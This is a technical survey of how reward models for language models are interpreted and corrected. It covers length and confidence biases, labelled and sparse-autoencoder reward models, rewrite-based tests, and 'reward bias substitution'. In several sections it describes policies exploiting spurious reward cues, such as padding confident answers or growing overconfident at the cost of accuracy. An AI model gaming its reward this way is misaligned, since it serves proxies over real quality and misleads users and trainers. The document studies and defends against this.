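The simplest readable account is a regression of the reward on named attributes. Few studies report how much of the reward's variance such a regression explains. In the study by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, human ratings of five attributes explained less than half of the variance among responses to the same prompt. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* fits a small neural network to a list of features and assigns each feature a share of the network's predictions. A relatively small set of features explains much of the reward model's performance. This result does not measure how closely a surrogate matches the reward, because performance and reward are different targets.

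A regression can also combine situations in which an attribute has opposite effects. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, mentioning a professional lowered the reward in two training environments and slightly raised it in the third. The reward's standard deviation ranged from 0.84 to 2.73, so the researchers standardised the rewards before comparing coefficients. The reversal shows why an analyst should fit different kinds of prompt separately before reporting an average effect. It does not show that one reward model is inconsistent, because each environment had its own reward.

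A harder problem arises when a language model rates the attributes and shares the reward model's bias. Suppose that a reward model computes

$$f = H + 0.5\,L,$$

where $H$ is true helpfulness and $L$ is length, both on standardised scales. A language model rates helpfulness for the analyst, but it also favours long responses, so its rating is $H + 0.5L$ too. A regression on this rating and length gives the rating a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0. Fidelity is perfect, and the account makes the reward model look as if it ignores length.

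When a concept rating partly reflects response length, a surrogate that uses the rating can hide the reward model's reliance on length, just as it can with a leaky concept detector. Neither the residuals nor a ceiling model would reveal this, because the rating already accounts for the effect of length. The analyst can check for this by having the rater score responses that differ in length but not in content. Comparison with human ratings also helps, although people can favour long answers too.

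Even the correlation between two attributes can depend on how the analyst measures them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict on Reddit. Other Reddit users had judged these people to be at fault, so endorsing their behaviour was a sign of excessive agreement. A language model judged which responses endorsed the person. Those responses were 124.5 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the responding model and the prompt.

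When the researchers asked the eight models for a yes-or-no verdict instead, agreement had no reliable association with length. The difference was 15 characters, and its confidence interval just included zero. A model may express agreement differently in a long answer and in a verdict, so the discrepancy doesn't necessarily mean that the judge was biased. But how well length appears to stand in for agreement depends on which measure an analyst uses.

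### ArmoRM's labelled components

Some developers build the readable account into the reward model. ArmoRM learns from labelled ratings to compute 19 scores, with names such as "helpfulness", "safety" and "verbosity". A small network then sets the weight of each score based on the prompt. The weighted sum is the actual reward, not an approximation of it like a surrogate's output.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that ArmoRM's individual scores are still opaque. The helpfulness score is in effect another reward network, trained on helpfulness ratings. If the raters preferred long answers, the score may depend on length even though ArmoRM has a separate verbosity score.

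The most direct check of the labels is an audit that one researcher posted online without peer review. It measured how often each component gave a higher score to the response people preferred. On 800 pairs from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, only "readability" reached the audit's threshold of 65 percent. The rate was 52 percent for "safety" and 43 percent for "helpfulness". On RewardBench, whose pairs target particular abilities, 17 of the 19 components reached the threshold.

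The researcher then chose pairs from another dataset, HelpSteer2, in which human ratings differed clearly on one property and little on the others. The verbosity component identified the more verbose response in 95 percent of the pairs chosen for verbosity. In the pairs chosen for helpfulness, the helpfulness component identified the more helpful response 67 percent of the time, while the components for safety, harmlessness, instruction following and engagement did so 71 or 72 percent of the time.

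This is reasonable evidence that the verbosity component tracks verbosity, but weak evidence about the other labels. The gap between 67 and 72 percent could be chance, as there were only about 200 helpfulness pairs. The poor results on Anthropic's data are also hard to interpret, because the researcher used the first 800 pairs instead of a random sample, and the dataset mixes choices of the more helpful response with choices of the less harmful one. If most of those 800 choices were about harm, we would expect a low figure for helpfulness, since refusing a dangerous request is often the less helpful response.

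The audit also found that the components overlap heavily. On the Anthropic data, the rank correlation was 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness and 0.86 between safety and honesty. A large weight on "safety" is therefore weak evidence that ArmoRM rewarded safety rather than honesty. The measurements in *reward-lens* are consistent with this overlap. One part of ArmoRM's final layer was among the ten largest contributors to the reward difference on at least 192 of 200 pairs, whether the pairs concerned helpfulness, safety or correctness. But the final layer dominated another reward model in the same way, so this pattern may be unrelated to the labels.

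### Sparse-autoencoder reward models

Instead of relying on labelled ratings, Zhang and colleagues take the features from a language model's own activations. They train a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model. They then discard the later layers and train a reward model called SARM on human preferences. Its reward is

$$r = \sum_i z_i\,w_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the response and $w_i$ is its learned weight. With the larger Llama model they used, there are 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once.

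Anyone can read the weights, but the language model GPT-4o names the features, using examples of text that activates each one. "Ethical considerations" has a positive weight and "harmful actions and advice" a negative one, as one would hope. But the three examples for "ethical considerations" include a stock closing line that invites further questions, and two of the three for "calculations and programming" give the final answer in a box. These features might partly detect polite phrases and a layout common in maths solutions. Three examples per feature are too few to tell, but they show how a name can hide a stylistic cue.

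Zhang and colleagues also took the feature most closely associated with safety and multiplied its weight by a constant. Rewards rose for the preferred responses to safety prompts and barely changed elsewhere.

Because the reward is a weighted sum, this change can affect only responses in which the feature is active. The test therefore shows where the feature is active, but not that it represents safety. A feature that detected the usual wording of refusals would probably give the same result. An analyst could distinguish the two by adding that wording to an unsafe answer or removing it from a safe one.

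Some features also have no name, because they were rarely active in the text used for naming. Named features could account for only a small share of the reward even if the autoencoder describes the activations well. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) found that all of an autoencoder's features explained 99.7 percent of the variance in an ordinary language model's activations at one position. The fifteen features interpreted as relevant to the study's task explained only 30.7 percent.

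With SARM, an analyst can measure this gap directly by adding up the contributions of the named features and comparing the sum with the full reward on new responses. As with a completeness score, only a poor match would be conclusive.

Zhang and colleagues' main experiments show that the readable form doesn't have to make a reward model less accurate. The best SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 66.5 for ArmoRM. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a random one lowered SARM's score to 68.4. But the experiments don't vary length or formatting while keeping the content fixed, and the scores don't measure reliance on cues that the benchmark fails to separate from quality.

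### Rewriting a response to change one property

As with images, the hard part of an intervention on text is to change only one property. A language model can rewrite a review from positive to negative, but it may also correct typos, shorten the text or make it more formal. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for these side effects by rewriting twice. They have a language model turn a positive response negative and then turn the result positive again. Both versions have now passed through the rewriter, so they should share its habits. For an originally positive response $y$, the estimated effect of positive sentiment is

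$$R(\text{second rewrite of } y) - R(\text{first rewrite of } y).$$

If the original response is negative, the first rewrite is the positive one, so the order of subtraction is reversed. Reber and colleagues average these differences over many responses.

Suppose that positive sentiment adds 0.3 to the reward and typos subtract 0.5. Every original response has typos, and the rewriter always removes them. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives an effect of −0.2 for the positive originals, because the typo penalty outweighs the benefit of the sentiment. For the negative originals, the same comparison gives 0.8.

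If 80 percent of the originals are positive, these two estimates average to zero, and the analyst would conclude that sentiment does not affect the reward. Comparing the two rewrites gives 0.3 in every case because neither contains typos.

Reber and colleagues prove that this method gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must add to that of the target property without any interaction. In their experiments, spurious associations heavily influenced simpler comparisons. ArmoRM's scores also shifted when they changed the sentiment of responses and then changed it back, although perfect rewriting would have restored the original scores.

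The correction can fail when a cue is closely tied to the target property. For example, a reward model might score only length, while the rewriter adds 100 words whenever it makes a response more helpful and removes 100 whenever it makes one less helpful. The two rewrites then differ by 100 words as well as in helpfulness, so the method attributes the effect of length to helpfulness.

An analyst should measure length and the other suspected cues in both rewrites. If the rewrites differ in these cues, the analyst can change the instructions to require equal length, or regress the change in reward on the changes in all the measured properties. Running the surrogate on the same pairs shows whether its helpfulness feature is a proxy for another property.

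### Suppressing length can strengthen other cues

Developers often respond to a length cue by subtracting the part of the reward that length predicts. This can go wrong if length is only a proxy for another property. Suppose a reward model rewards confident wording and does not use length. Hedging makes responses longer, so confidence and length have a correlation of −0.6. If both are standardised, a surrogate that contains only length has a slope of −0.6, so the reward model appears to penalise long responses.

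Subtracting the surrogate's prediction gives a corrected reward of

$$C + 0.6\,L.$$

The corrected reward has no correlation with length on the audit data, but confidence keeps its full weight, and each extra unit of length now adds 0.6 at a fixed level of confidence. A policy trained on this reward could score higher by padding confident answers. An auditor relying on the length-only surrogate would have mistaken length for the original cue, which was confidence, and using the surrogate as a correction would have made length a second cue.

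Lamparth and colleagues describe a similar problem in published corrections. One method fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it. Across five reward models, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval, a set of varied instructions. But these correlations pooled responses to different prompts. Among responses to the same prompt, all four newer reward models had negative correlations after the correction, and three of these were stronger than the correlations before it.

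On the school maths problems, all five models ended with positive correlations, and the correlations for the four newer models were stronger than before. In one case, choosing the response with the highest corrected reward lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

The researchers use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where suppressing one spurious property shifts optimisation to another without improving the true reward. They demonstrated it by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a Skywork reward model and varying the penalty for each token (a word or part of a word). They used no penalty and two levels of penalty, with four random seeds for each.

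| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response length, tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and agreement with the user showed no statistically reliable change. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes. However, the experiment doesn't show that greater confidence caused the fall in accuracy, because shorter answers may have been less accurate for other reasons. It also covers only one language model and one reward model. The researchers include Fein and Lamparth, who led the earlier study of five reward models.

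A simple calculation explains how removing one cue can strengthen another. In a common form of training, a penalty keeps the new policy close to a reference policy. The best policy then gives each response the probability

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp(R(x,y)/\beta),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Let the reward be $w_L L + w_C C$. If length and confidence follow a joint normal distribution under the reference policy, with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, training raises average confidence by

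$$\frac{w_C + \rho\,w_L}{\beta}.$$

With weights of 0.5 on length and 1 on confidence and a correlation of −0.5 between them, the increase in confidence is $0.75/\beta$. Removing the reward for length raises it to $1/\beta$, although the weight on confidence is unchanged. If the correlation is +0.5, removing the same reward lowers the increase from $1.25/\beta$ to $1/\beta$. The effect of removing the length reward therefore depends on how length and confidence correlate in the reference policy's responses, and this correlation may differ in a separate audit dataset.

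Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. They construct four cases with the same reward, correction and audit data, but different reference policies. The correction succeeds in the first case, succeeds with a side effect in the second, replaces one cue with another in the third, and overcorrects in the fourth. No score computed on the audit data can distinguish these cases, even if it uses the true reward. They can be distinguished by measuring the true reward and all the spurious properties on the policies trained before and after the correction. None of the 30 published works on corrections that the researchers surveyed reported all of these measurements.

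If length is the only spurious cue in a surrogate, a length weight near zero is therefore weak evidence that the reward model is sound. The weight on "quality" may hide the model's reliance on confidence or agreement, which a policy may exploit more after a length correction. To check this without training a policy, the analyst can generate many responses to each prompt and select the one with the highest reward, both before and after the correction. Comparing the length, confidence, agreement and correctness of the two sets of selected responses shows what the new reward favours. Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating such tests with at least two different reference policies.

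### Removing cues during training

Corrections like these require someone to name the cue. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* proposes a reward model, CausalRM, that tries to separate relevant from irrelevant information without that step. CausalRM splits its internal representation of a response into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and computes the reward from the causal part alone.

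Training rewards the causal part for predicting people's preferences but penalises it for keeping unnecessary information. The two parts together must also reconstruct the original description, which discourages the model from discarding information. A second predictor estimates the preferences from the non-causal part, and the model learns to make accurate estimates impossible.

The researchers trained CausalRM on maths solutions and general dialogue, starting from 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 language models. They report more accurate rewards and better policies than with competing methods, and less sensitivity to length and agreement. These results are encouraging, but the training objective can't guarantee that the "causal" part contains only legitimate reasons for reward.

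If annotators usually chose longer responses, length would help predict their choices. Training would then favor keeping length in the causal part of CausalRM, and the second predictor would push it out of the non-causal part. The penalty on unnecessary information would help only if length added little predictive information beyond the content. The label "causal" therefore needs the same tests as "helpfulness" or "safety".

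Collecting more preferences of the same kind may not solve the problem either. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) describe two ways for a model to acquire a spurious cue. The cue may be more common in the preferred responses, or it may correlate with a property that people do prefer. Both depend on how the data were produced, so a larger sample from the same source does not remove them.

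Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in a spurious property. During training, each response in a tie is equally likely to be labeled the winner, so the cue no longer predicts which one wins. Under simplifying assumptions, this reduces the model's reliance on the cue. They also show that a well-chosen subset of ties can work about as well as a larger random one. They study language models trained directly on preferences, whose rewards are implicit in the probabilities they give to responses, but ties can also be used to test a separate reward model.

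An analyst can measure how strongly the cue affects the reward by averaging the squared difference in reward across ties, which are pairs of responses that differ in the cue but not in quality. A surrogate that omits the cue would miss this difference entirely. Making a tie requires changing the cue without changing the response's quality, so the analyst has to check ties for side effects as carefully as other rewrites.
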